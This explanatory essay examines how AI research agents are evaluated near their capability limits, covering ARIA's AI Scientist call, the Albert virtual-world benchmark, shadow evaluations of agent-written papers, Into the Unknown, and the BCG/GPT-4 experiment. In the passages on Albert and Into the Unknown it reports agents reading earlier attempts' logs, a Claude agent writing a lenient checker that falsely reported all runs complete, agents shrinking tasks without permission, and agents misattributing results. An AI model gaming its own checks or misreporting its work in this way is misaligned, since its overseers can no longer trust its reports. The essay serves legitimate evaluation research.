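Outside checks have cast doubt on an autonomous lab's results before. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, whose researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials on its own within days. Other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. ARIA's site visit would not necessarily catch a problem like this, because it is meant to verify that the AI system is doing the work, and a system can do that and still reach a wrong conclusion.

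Outsiders may never learn how each team did. Rowstron told Decoding Science that ARIA would publish a high-level synthesis but no detailed results for individual teams. The call's terms, however, allow ARIA to publish a summary of each contract and its outcomes, with confidential information removed, so it could release more.

If ARIA leaves publication to the teams, those with good results will have more reason to publish. Suppose six of the 12 systems solve their extension problems, and all six of those teams publish but only two of the others do. A reader would then find six successes and two failures, a success rate of 75% instead of the true 50%. ARIA could prevent this by publishing a count of solved base and extension problems without team names, which would reveal nothing confidential.

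### Applicants who choose their own tasks

A team knows far more about its system than ARIA does, and letting the team choose both problems uses that knowledge. But the team also wants to win the grant and be invited into later programmes, so its choices may not show where it thinks the system's limits are.

The safest base problem is one the system has nearly solved already. In August 2025, two months before the call opened, NC State's *Meet Rainbow* (2025) announced a multi-robot laboratory that finds high-performance quantum dots and can run up to 1,000 experiments a day without human intervention. Abolhasani, who now co-leads the quantum-dot project with Lila, worked on that laboratory. His record makes a forecast of success more credible, but it also means that ARIA would learn little from success on a similar problem that it could not have learned from the earlier work. Lila's base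 problem may be quite different from what Rainbow did. ARIA tried to discourage trivial choices by asking for base problems that mattered, but an important problem can still be similar to one the system has worked on before.

A team that wants to look ambitious may choose an extension problem far beyond its system's abilities, since ARIA asked for high impact and said that the system might fail. The system would then almost certainly fail, and ARIA would learn very little about the limits of what the system can do. A team that wants to impress ARIA with its results may instead choose a problem that sounds very hard but that it privately expects to solve. If ARIA thinks the chance of success is 20% and the team thinks it is 70%, a success carries 2.3 bits of surprise for ARIA and only 0.5 for the team. ARIA would conclude that the system had exceeded expectations, even though the team had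 thought success was likely.

ARIA could have reduced this issue by asking each team to estimate, before work began, its probability of success on each problem. The published rules include no such request, and ARIA has described the harder problem in different ways. In the call, ARIA wrote that the system "may struggle" with it, but on its *AI Scientist* page for applicants, only that it "may be more challenging". In the Decoding Science interview, Rowstron called it a problem that applicants think their system "cannot yet solve". By January 2026, ARIA's list of funded projects on its *AI Scientist* page described the system as "likely to struggle" with it. Applicants may therefore have aimed at different chances of success.

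If the forecasts were numerical, the 12 projects together could test them in a way that no single project can. Suppose every team had given its system a 90% chance of solving the base problem. About 11 of the 12 should then succeed. Three or more failures would be only weak evidence against the forecasts, since that would happen about 11% of the time even if they were right. Four or more would happen less than 3% of the time, and would be good evidence that the teams were overconfident.

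Even without probabilities, ARIA can check whether teams know which of their two problems is harder by looking at the projects in which the system solves exactly one. If the teams were guessing, the solved problem would be the base problem about half the time. With five such projects, it would be the base problem in all five by chance only 1 time in 32. That result would show that developers can rank two problems of their own choosing, which is useful for a funder to know, though much less than a map of what the systems can do.

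That check works only if a system can solve the extension without solving the base, which may be impossible when the extension builds on the base. For example, a system that has to find a drug target and then a molecule that acts on it can't succeed at the second step if it has no target. In a project of this kind, a system could never fail the easy task and pass the hard one, which is the outcome that would best reveal a jagged frontier. One failure could also count as two, since a system that got stuck on the base would fail the extension without really attempting it.

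### What changes between the two problems

A "harder" or "more generic" version of the base problem will usually differ from it in several ways, as the two arena tasks did. For example, a team's base problem might be to make one known type of quantum dot brighter by adjusting temperature and reaction time, and its extension might be to find a new type that contains no toxic metals and stays bright for a year. The extension involves more possible recipes, less literature, an additional goal and a much slower measurement. The system could fail because of the slow measurement alone, which has little to do with how well it reasons.

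The system may also change between the two problems. ARIA did not want to pay for development, but it told applicants it accepted "some optimisation of the existing system" for the extension problem. A team might give the system a new tool or rewrite its instructions before the harder task. The two results would then come from different versions, and a success on the extension might reflect the engineers' improvements more than the original system's abilities. A research funder may not mind, because it would also tune a system before relying on it. But ARIA would need a record of each change to know which version the result applies to.

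Another difference is that both problems have to fit into nine months, and ARIA's rules do not say how to divide the time between them. If a broken instrument delays the base problem by three months, the extension may fail only because the project ran out of time. Laboratory experiments are also slow and expensive, so most teams will probably attempt each problem once or a few times, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

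Human help makes the results harder to compare. ARIA required teams to declare it, but the call provides no common scale for measuring it. When a robot jams at night in the A-Lab, a graduate student gets an alert and can log in from bed to try to fix it. One team might report this as maintenance and another as a human intervention in the experiment. Someone who tells the system that its hypothesis is hopeless may spend less time than the student but contribute far more to the result. To separate these cases, teams would have to report what each person decided as well as what they did.

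ARIA also expressed interest in other measurements: how long a system takes to reach an insight, how many instruments it can coordinate, how many experimental steps it can accurately plan, and which sources it considered. It let each team choose which to report, so teams could choose the ones that favored their systems. If one team reported speed and another reported the number of instruments, ARIA could not use those figures to compare the teams, even if both were accurate.

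### No common task and no control group

The call does not describe a task that all 12 systems must attempt. If one system improves a quantum dot and another fails to design a cancer vaccine, the results can't show whether the systems differ in ability or the problems differ in difficulty. A shared laboratory task would be hard to arrange because the systems are specialised and use different equipment. ARIA has since tested different models on the same simulated research problems with its own AI Scientist, Albert, described in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026). Albert was not one of the 12 funded systems.

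The call does not describe a control group. A success on either problem would therefore show that the system, its laboratory and the people around it could together produce the result, but not how much the AI contributed. Suppose a battery laboratory runs 500 automated experiments and finds a better material. A program that picks recipes at random might have found one just as good in 500 experiments, and a human chemist might have needed only 50.

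For Chadha, success means progress earlier than ARIA would expect from a human-led team. That is at least a comparison, but ARIA could easily expect too little on a problem that few people have tried. Running a simple search program on the same equipment would be a fairly cheap control in projects that mainly optimise a recipe, but much less useful in a project that has to explain a disease.

### Whether a failed extension costs a team its payment

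ARIA agreed to pay a fixed price within 30 days of a team completing all its deliverables, and was open to paying for each deliverable separately. When an applicant asked whether the deliverables depended on success, ARIA answered that they would depend on fair reporting, and that it would need evidence of the work "even if the experiment has failed". A team whose system tests a good hypothesis and finds it false should therefore still be paid if it reports the work fairly, which removes one reason to choose an easy extension.

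The protection is less clear when the system itself fails. If it cannot come up with a testable hypothesis for the extension, or designs an experiment that the laboratory cannot run, the team might have no completed experiments to report. The rules let ARIA end a contract with 30 days' notice if a supplier does not provide the agreed service. Yet this failure would be very informative, since ARIA wants to know at which stage AI Scientists get stuck. The three deliverables are also not tied to either problem, so the published wording does not specify how far a team has to get with the extension. ARIA said it would refine the deliverables in contract negotiations, where it could settle both points.

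The timing of payments matters most to small teams. Under the default arrangement, a start-up could have to cover up to £500,000 of costs for nine months before receiving anything. It would have good reason to make sure it could deliver a complete report on the base problem, and to spend only the remaining time on the extension. Payment for each deliverable would ease this pressure, but failure would still hurt the team's reputation with a funder that may offer larger contracts later.

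### A test for a funder's own decisions

Many of these weaknesses would be serious in a scientific comparison of AI systems, but ARIA did not set out to make one. It described the call as exploratory and said the results would help it decide whether to bring AI Scientists into its programmes as partners, or to start new research programmes to develop them. To decide, ARIA needs to know whether the systems work in real laboratories, how much human help they need and whether their developers are honest about the systems' limits. It can learn much of that from nine months of meetings and a visit to each team, without setting a common task. Because the teams choose their own problems, ARIA also sees the systems working in the fields they were built for, where it would be most likely to use them.

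The design is less suited to two further uses that ARIA has in mind. One is as a baseline for larger calls in future, according to Infobae. The twelve pairs of problems change with the applicants, so they cannot serve as a fixed baseline, although ARIA could ask the same teams to try their failed extensions again in a year or two. The teams would have to make sure that the newer systems could not simply look up a solution published in the meantime.

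ARIA also plans to use its public synthesis to describe the state of the art, including where AI Scientists are delivering and where they are only promising. The 12 systems can provide good examples of both, but they can't show how often AI Scientists in general succeed, because ARIA selected them for their apparent strength and their developers picked the problems. Readers would need the forecasts, the human contributions and the failed extensions to judge even those 12.

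## Tests of AI systems on research questions

ARIA's funded laboratory projects have no public results on their two problems, but three other tests from 2026 have results on how AI systems handle research questions near or beyond their limits. ARIA ran one of them in simulated laboratories. In the other two, researchers gave AI agents questions from their own unpublished papers or ideas for follow-up work they had not yet done.

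### Discovering invented laws

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) address a common objection to AI Scientists, that language models learn from existing text and so can find only simple consequences of rules they have already seen. Their *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes the same experiments in almost the same words, so the two papers amount to one study.

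The pair built an AI Scientist, Albert, and put it in five virtual worlds: chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours to work out the rules.

Albert divides the work among several agents that run on the same language model. An Explorer takes the first measurements. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, and an experiment for each. A Director chooses which hypothesis to test, a Technician runs the experiment, and the cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory. If the records get too long for the model to read, a Chronicler condenses them.

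The simulation shows whether a model has discovered a rule or recalled it, because the simulation's rules contradict what the model has read. Suppose an AI Scientist studies a real chemical reaction and reports that heat speeds it up. It may have learned this from the experiment, or it may be repeating a textbook. In a virtual world, the designers could make heat slow every reaction. A system that relied on memory would get this wrong, so a correct answer would be good evidence that it had learned from its experiments. This example is invented because ARIA keeps the real rules secret to prevent future models from training on them.

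This method answers only part of the objection. Albert may still use its memory to decide what kinds of rule to look for, such as a threshold or an inverse relationship. It can discover that heat slows reactions in the virtual world without inventing a new concept. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that virtual worlds created with the help of AI models may suit AI models.

The separation also fails if agents can look up the answers. In early runs, when old logs were visible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of finding the rules themselves. Rowstron and Chadha did not consider this cheating, because old logs are relevant evidence, but the runs were no longer independent, so they isolated each run from the others.

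Knowing science and being able to experiment are different abilities. Ai2's *evaluating scientific discovery agents* notes that in 2022 the best models scored highly on multiple-choice school science exams but below 10% when they had to experiment in a simple virtual environment. Albert is a harder test of the ability to experiment, because knowledge of real science can be misleading.

The results varied greatly between worlds. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. The two models had different strengths even with the same harness, which is consistent with a jagged frontier. Scores rose sharply for models released in the six months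 before the test. The paper is from June 2026, before GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may find rules that the tested models missed.

Gemini and GPT models counted the rules in each submitted theory, and people checked many of the counts. Rowstron and Chadha reported the best of three runs in each world. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in one run would do so at least once in three runs about 66% of the time, so the scores show what a model can sometimes do rather than what it does reliably. Rowstron and Chadha also did not subtract points for wrong rules. They point out that a model that finds three rules and invents two may score the same as one that finds three and invents none, although the second has done better science.

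In a separate test, Albert had to choose 40 settings to make a material as good as possible, with a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. Rowstron and Chadha tested it with and without the ability to write code and a memory of useful strategies from earlier runs, running each setup 50 times. Neither addition reliably improved the score. When Gemini 3.1 could write code, it found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's programs were often sensible in principle but too large for the computing limits. The test also included an ordinary optimisation program for comparison, a kind of control that ARIA's funding call did not require.

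### Answering the question of an unpublished paper

Albert's designers knew the right answers because they had written the rules. In real research nobody knows the answers in advance, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers who have already spent months on the question. In this method, which the paper calls a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent cannot look up their findings because the findings are not online.

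Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers could break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal settings. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from earlier data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly. The authors wrote the questions for the agent without hinting at promising approaches.

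Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question using OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days (including a one-day extension), a $3,000 budget for using the model, and separate credits for running experiments. It could search the web and have other AI systems review its drafts.

On the conference's scale, the authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

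The agents handled the early and technical stages well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The persona agent also found that training a model on the style associated with misbehaviour did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that its reviewer considered significant.

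The agents' problems began when they tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data and dropped promising ideas after weak tests. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. Instead of starting again with the roughly 110 hours it had left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector using the model's internal signals would do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent made the same mistake as an evaluator who concludes that a system lacks an ability after seeing it fail several times.

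The agents' own AI reviewers did not recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds of revision, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

Twelve of the paper's co-authors made forecasts before seeing any results. Their median forecast gave an agent's paper a 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, so a rejection carried only about half a bit of surprise. The engineering was more surprising, because nine of the 11 people who answered that question thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. The forecasters also gave a 60% chance of a "moderate" success, which meant a novel and defensible answer or one that impressed the reviewer. This forecast is hard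 to judge because the minor findings may or may not qualify.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether the model or harness was to blame. This agent did better by using a real set of shifted data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, began its larger experiments too late, and produced no novel contribution.

### How much two rejections can show

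Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were so poor that neither bias is likely to have changed the verdict. Some of the faults, such as the excess pages and the leap from a few failures to a general claim, are not matters of taste. The AI reviewers' rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because those reviewers never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

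A bigger weakness is the lack of a human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, while the agents had six days. Human researchers with the same six days might also have written papers that a leading conference would reject. Having the original authors grade such a paper alongside the agent's, without knowing which was which, could have addressed both this problem and the reviewers' possible bias.

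The number of papers is also small, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them from their own network. A member of the core team was a co-author of the TabPFN paper, and some members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. The team disclosed this and released the reviews, but kept the detailed logs of one run private because its paper was still unpublished. The agents also had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed them towards presenting a failed search as a finding.

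### Following up scientists' own work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research problems. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, suggested ways to extend their own papers. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each extension had to be unpublished, as far as the scientist knew, and possible to pursue on computers alone. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

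The scientists also set the conditions for a successful paper. An AI model turned these conditions into detailed instructions and scoring questions, which the scientists corrected. The agents knew all the conditions in advance, so the hard part was meeting them.

Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and a powerful server or a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times so it could check and improve its work. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours each.

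GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times on three conditions. Lee and colleagues' main measure requires a submission to pass every item, but they also report how many pass at least 90%:

| Condition | Passed every item | Passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the paper's claims match the work | 21 of 135 | 31 of 135 |
| Completeness: all the required parts are there | 1 of 135 | 15 of 135 |
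| Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's standard | 0 of 135 | 12 of 135 |

No submission fully met all three conditions. On integrity, 21 submissions passed and 114 failed. Of those that passed, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5.

Requiring every item to pass is strict. If a rubric had 30 independent items and an agent passed each of them 95% of the time, it would pass all 30 only about one time in five. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency combined but never met the scientist's full standard. The agents therefore partly succeeded despite the score of zero. The judge found that the agent had missed the scientific targets in 83 submissions, but more submissions, 128, lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments.

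Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program that checked its progress against that schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 runs, the agent noticed a shortfall but did not fix it, and in 21 it reduced the task without permission. Lee and colleagues write that these 64 runs came from 105 submissions, which is the number seven agents would produce, but also that they cover all nine agents. The audit may therefore partly predate the final results.

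### What the integrity failures mean

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that invented results were not the usual problem in the 114 failures. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's. Such errors still make a paper unreliable, and they are harder to catch than invented numbers because a reader who searches the files for the number will find it.

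The count of failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company grade 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many on integrity as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. If the same ratio held for all 135, about 42 would pass and 93 would still fail. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the contestants and came first. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism, but 30 submissions are too few to rule it out.

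Even the finding that no submission met all three conditions is less certain than it looks. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times. Claude's four verdicts on whether a submission met all three conditions agreed for 51 of the 52 (98.1%). On the remaining submission, the verdicts differed, so at least one must have been a pass.

Lee and colleagues also compared the judge's official grades with the scientists' opinions of papers by three agents. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had met their goals, and the judge's grades agreed with all of them. Among the criticisms the rubrics covered, the grades agreed with about four in five of the major weaknesses the scientists named as reviewers, and with about two-thirds of their points about quality and impact. The comparison covers only faults the scientists found, so it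 does not show how often the judge criticizes something a scientist would accept.

### Where in the research cycle failure begins

The agents in these tests usually struggled more with deciding whether an experiment was good enough and what to do next than with running it. In the shadow evaluation, these problems began with the first tests of each hypothesis, while in *Into the Unknown* they were most visible when agents checked their work and wrote it up. In both studies, agents rarely went back far enough after a failure. The agents that ran longest in *Into the Unknown* were among the weakest, so extra time alone would probably not fix this.

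Part of the difference comes from the designs. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* chose the direction of research, so their test could not show whether an agent would have chosen a bad one. Albert uses a separate agent for each stage, which could in principle make the source of a failure easiest to identify. Rowstron and Chadha say they can often tell whether a failure came from a bad hypothesis, a poor choice of experiment, weak execution or lost information, but they do not report how often each was the cause.

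The two tests of paper-writing had different results on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their final papers. But all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions to *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity, even though the same model had written both of the rejected papers. One reason may be that Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to check its assistants' work, and it caught five false or misleading reports. They were also looking for deception, while a careless mismatch between a paper and its code was enough to fail *Into the Unknown*.

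A failure may begin at an earlier stage than the one where it becomes visible. A weak conclusion can come from poor reasoning about the results or from an experiment that could never have answered the question. An evaluator could distinguish these causes by giving the system a good version of one stage. If the TabPFN agent had received a well-designed experiment on its first day and then written a good paper, its problem would have been experimental design. If it had still written a bad paper, at least one later stage would also have been at fault.

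## A randomised experiment with consultants on both sides of the boundary

The AI agents in those tests did most of the work themselves, but in an office a person more often works with an AI system and decides how much of its output to use. In May and June 2023, researchers from Harvard and other universities worked with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, to test how access to GPT-4 changed the work of 758 BCG consultants. They gave about half of the consultants tasks they expected GPT-4 to handle well, and the rest a task they had designed to mislead it. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported the results in a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and the journal *Organization Science* published a revised version under that title in 2026. The figures below come from the published version unless noted otherwise.

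### How the experiment worked

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to develop a new shoe and 373 to advise Kleding, a fictional company with brands for men, women and children. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to measure their starting ability. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants in each group to work without AI, with GPT-4 through a chat tool, or with the same tool plus an "overview" of videos and documents on writing good prompts. Of the consultants with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once.

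The shoe project had 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Consultants had 90 minutes and could not leave early. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

In the Kleding case, consultants had up to an hour to read a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. They then wrote a note telling the chief executive which of the three brands to invest in to increase revenue, and how to improve it. Only one choice of brand was correct.

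### Finding a task that GPT-4 would get wrong

The researchers and BCG adapted the Kleding case from a business case that BCG uses in job interviews. In their version, the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything a consultant needed, but the interviews supplied with the case held details that pointed to a different brand. GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. The researchers tested and revised both sets of tasks several times before the experiment. They based their expectation of failure on these trial runs, whereas ARIA's applicants could rely on their own judgement of what their systems could do.

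Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in the working paper that a task of this kind was difficult to design because GPT-4 was so capable. Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, wrote in *centaurs and cyborgs*, on One Useful Thing, that the team used the AI's blind spots to make sure it gave a wrong but convincing answer.

According to the working paper, the researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 "would make an error", but according to the published version, they designed it so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to succeed. The later description is more cautious because it allows that a skilled user could have got the right answer from GPT-4. The task is outside the boundary only for the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with straightforward prompts and default settings.

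### What happened on each side

The table gives the average result in each condition.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Kleding: chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Kleding: coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
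| Kleding: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, about 16.6 of the 18 tasks instead of 14.8. They also worked 25.1% faster, measured by the time they took to reach the last task. Both percentages are averaged over the two AI conditions.

The best-known figure from the study, a 40% improvement in quality, comes from the working paper, which used two graders per answer. The published version used three and reports a gain of about 32%. Footwear design specialists later graded the same answers without knowing who had used AI. They found gains of 36% and 39% in the two AI conditions across all 18 tasks, but only 12% and 14% when they rated just the creativity of individual shoe ideas. Every set of graders found a benefit, but its size depended on who graded and what they looked for.

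On the Kleding case, AI access reduced the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points, from 84.5% to about 65%. The published version's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is 23%. Errors more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%. Given the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point drop runs from about 11 to 28 points, so the harm is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

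Consultants who had seen the overview did worst on Kleding. The gap between the two AI groups is weaker evidence, because a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect. Still, the overview did not protect people from the wrong answer. Both AI groups finished in about half the hour available, so they did not run out of time.

### What random assignment establishes

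Because consultants were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4, the two groups should have been alike on average in skill, experience and motivation. The differences between them on each set of tasks are therefore good evidence that access to AI caused the better results on the shoe project and the worse results on the Kleding task.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every figure in the study. The working paper reports that, among consultants with AI, those in the bottom half on the first task improved by 43% and those in the top half by 17%. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, not with a control group. Someone who scored badly on the first task partly through bad luck would probably have done better on the next one even without AI, so GPT-4 may not account for all of the difference between 43% and 17%.

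Random assignment also does not show where GPT-4's capability boundary lies. The researchers used pretests to choose tasks on either side of it, and the experiment measured the effects of AI access only on those tasks. It included no tasks of intermediate difficulty, such as a version of the Kleding case with plainer clues in the interviews, so it cannot show how difficult a task has to be before AI access starts to do harm.

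The published version uses "frontier" in two senses, which makes this harder to see. Sometimes it means the limit of what the AI can do, and sometimes the line between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes them do worse. These lines can be in different places. An AI system that usually picks the wrong brand might still help a consultant who asks it only to summarise the interviews. In the second sense, the experiment did establish that Kleding was outside the frontier for these consultants, because those with GPT-4 did worse.

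### One project and one case

The researchers acknowledge that using a single outside task is a limitation. The 18 inside tasks are also all steps in developing one shoe, so the experiment compares one project with one business case. Adding more consultants would make the estimates for these two more precise but would not show whether other projects and cases give similar results.

The Kleding case is probably not typical of tasks that AI does badly. The researchers wanted a problem on which consultants would excel and GPT-4 would struggle, so a bad suggestion could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, some consultants accepted its answer, and the rest did as well as they would have alone. About 23% of consultants would have to accept it for correct answers to fall from 84.5% to 65%. If the case had been so hard that only 30% of unaided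 consultants solved it, the same rate of acceptance would have lowered correct answers by only seven percentage points. The 19-point drop is best read as a demonstration that AI access can seriously mislead skilled people. It is a poor guide to how much harm to expect on an ordinary task beyond the AI's ability.

The two sets also differed in what the graders measured. Kleding answers could be marked right or wrong, but the shoe tasks had no correct answers. Other graders, who weren't told the correct brand, scored the Kleding notes from 1 to 10 for coherence and persuasiveness. AI access raised these scores by 18% without the overview and 25% with it, and it raised them even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. Judged by how well the work read, both sets were inside the frontier. AI did harm only on correctness, which was measured only for Kleding. If the shoe project had included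 a question with a checkable answer, such as the size of a market, AI might have lowered accuracy there too.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average, but because no consultant did both sets of tasks, nobody can tell from the results whether the people who gained most on the shoe project would also have been misled by GPT-4. The consultants also never had to choose which of two tasks to give to the AI, which is the decision people face at work when the frontier is jagged.

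### People with AI, and AI alone

The 65% success rate is for consultants using GPT-4. The published version does not report how often the model picked the correct brand by itself. If the model was nearly always wrong, as the researchers intended, then most consultants with access to it rejected or corrected its recommendation.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people kept in their answers to the shoe tasks. For each submitted answer, they found the closest GPT-4 response and counted the fewest character changes needed to turn one into the other. "Retainment" is one minus the ratio of that number to the length of the longer text. A 1,000-character answer that needed 130 changes would score 0.87. The most common average score was about that high, which means many consultants were in effect copying and pasting.

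On the shoe project, answers with higher retainment tended to get better grades, and consultants who had seen the overview copied more. Copying would have hurt performance on Kleding, which may explain why the overview group did worst there. The working paper says that people who did worse with AI tended to adopt its output blindly, but the retainment scores it cites for this come only from the shoe tasks. High retainment can also mean that someone refined the AI's answer through several good prompts before copying it. Mollick's explanation that the consultants "fell asleep at the wheel" is therefore plausible, but the published scores do not test it directly.

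### Later models and later trials

There seems to be no published rerun of the Kleding case on a model from 2025 or 2026, and no independent replication of the experiment. The regrading by footwear designers used new graders on the same answers, so it checks the scoring but not whether the effect holds for a new group of people.

The 2026 journal article therefore describes a model from the spring of 2023. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic evaluations trail behind current AI models, warns that an old result is not necessarily wrong. The finding that GPT-4 misled these consultants remains sound. But it is unknown whether the Kleding case is still outside the boundary, and the published version notes that any task may move inside when a new model comes out.

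A rerun would have to test the model alone as well as people using it. If a new model picked the right brand every time, consultants who copied it would get the right answer, and the case could no longer measure how well they catch an AI's mistakes. The researchers would then need a new case that the new model got wrong. They would also have to check that the model's training data did not include a discussion of Kleding, because the task's instructions have been public since September 2023.

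Later trials have mostly found benefits. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a large online experiment by Haslberger and colleagues with several kinds of task. AI improved speed and quality on all of them, especially on a complex but unambiguous comprehension task. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of legal work in which Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and a legal tool that looks up sources. Both improved overall quality on most tasks. These results extend the evidence from the shoe project to other kinds of work. They can't show whether people have become better at noticing when AI is wrong, because testing that requires a task on which the AI reliably fails.

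### Combinations of people and AI

Two comparisons often get mixed up in this research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" when the pair does better than either alone. The shoe project showed augmentation, but it could not show synergy because the researchers did not grade a complete set of answers from GPT-4 alone.

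A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI that do not generate text. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together helped more when the person was better than the AI, and often gave a worse result than the AI alone when the AI was better.

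The Kleding case does not fit that last pattern. The consultants were very good at it without help, presumably much better than GPT-4, but they did worse with AI. The kind of task may explain this. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains when people created something than when they made a decision, and the Kleding case required a decision. The shoe project was mostly creative work, which is another reason for caution about the contrast between the two sets. Part of the difference attributed to GPT-4's frontier could be a difference between creating and deciding. An experiment that separated the two would also need a decision that the AI gets right and a creative task that it does badly.

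*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to that meta-analysis, covers far more evidence. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary), which would lift an average person above about 70% of those working without AI. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis. The shortfall has not clearly grown, but better AI has not removed it either. Results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

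Practice with feedback may help people learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn this. Synergy appeared higher in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out, though this finding is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback and worse results when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. The BCG consultants did their practice case without AI, so they had no chance to see GPT-4 fail on a similar problem before relying on it for Kleding. Letting half of a new group see such a failure first would test whether feedback reduces the harm.

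## Matched versions of one task

To find out which difference between the shoe project and the Kleding case mattered, an evaluator would need matched versions of one task that differ in a single feature. The evaluator takes a task the model does well, changes one feature and predicts that the model will fail the new version. If the prediction holds over enough runs, the changed feature is responsible.

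In the arena, for example, the evaluator could move the reward farther away while keeping its size and direction the same. If the agent reaches the near reward in 19 of 20 runs and the far one in 4 of 20, the added distance caused the drop in success. The agent may have lost sight of the reward or run out of time. The evaluator can test each explanation with another matched version, such as one with a longer time limit.

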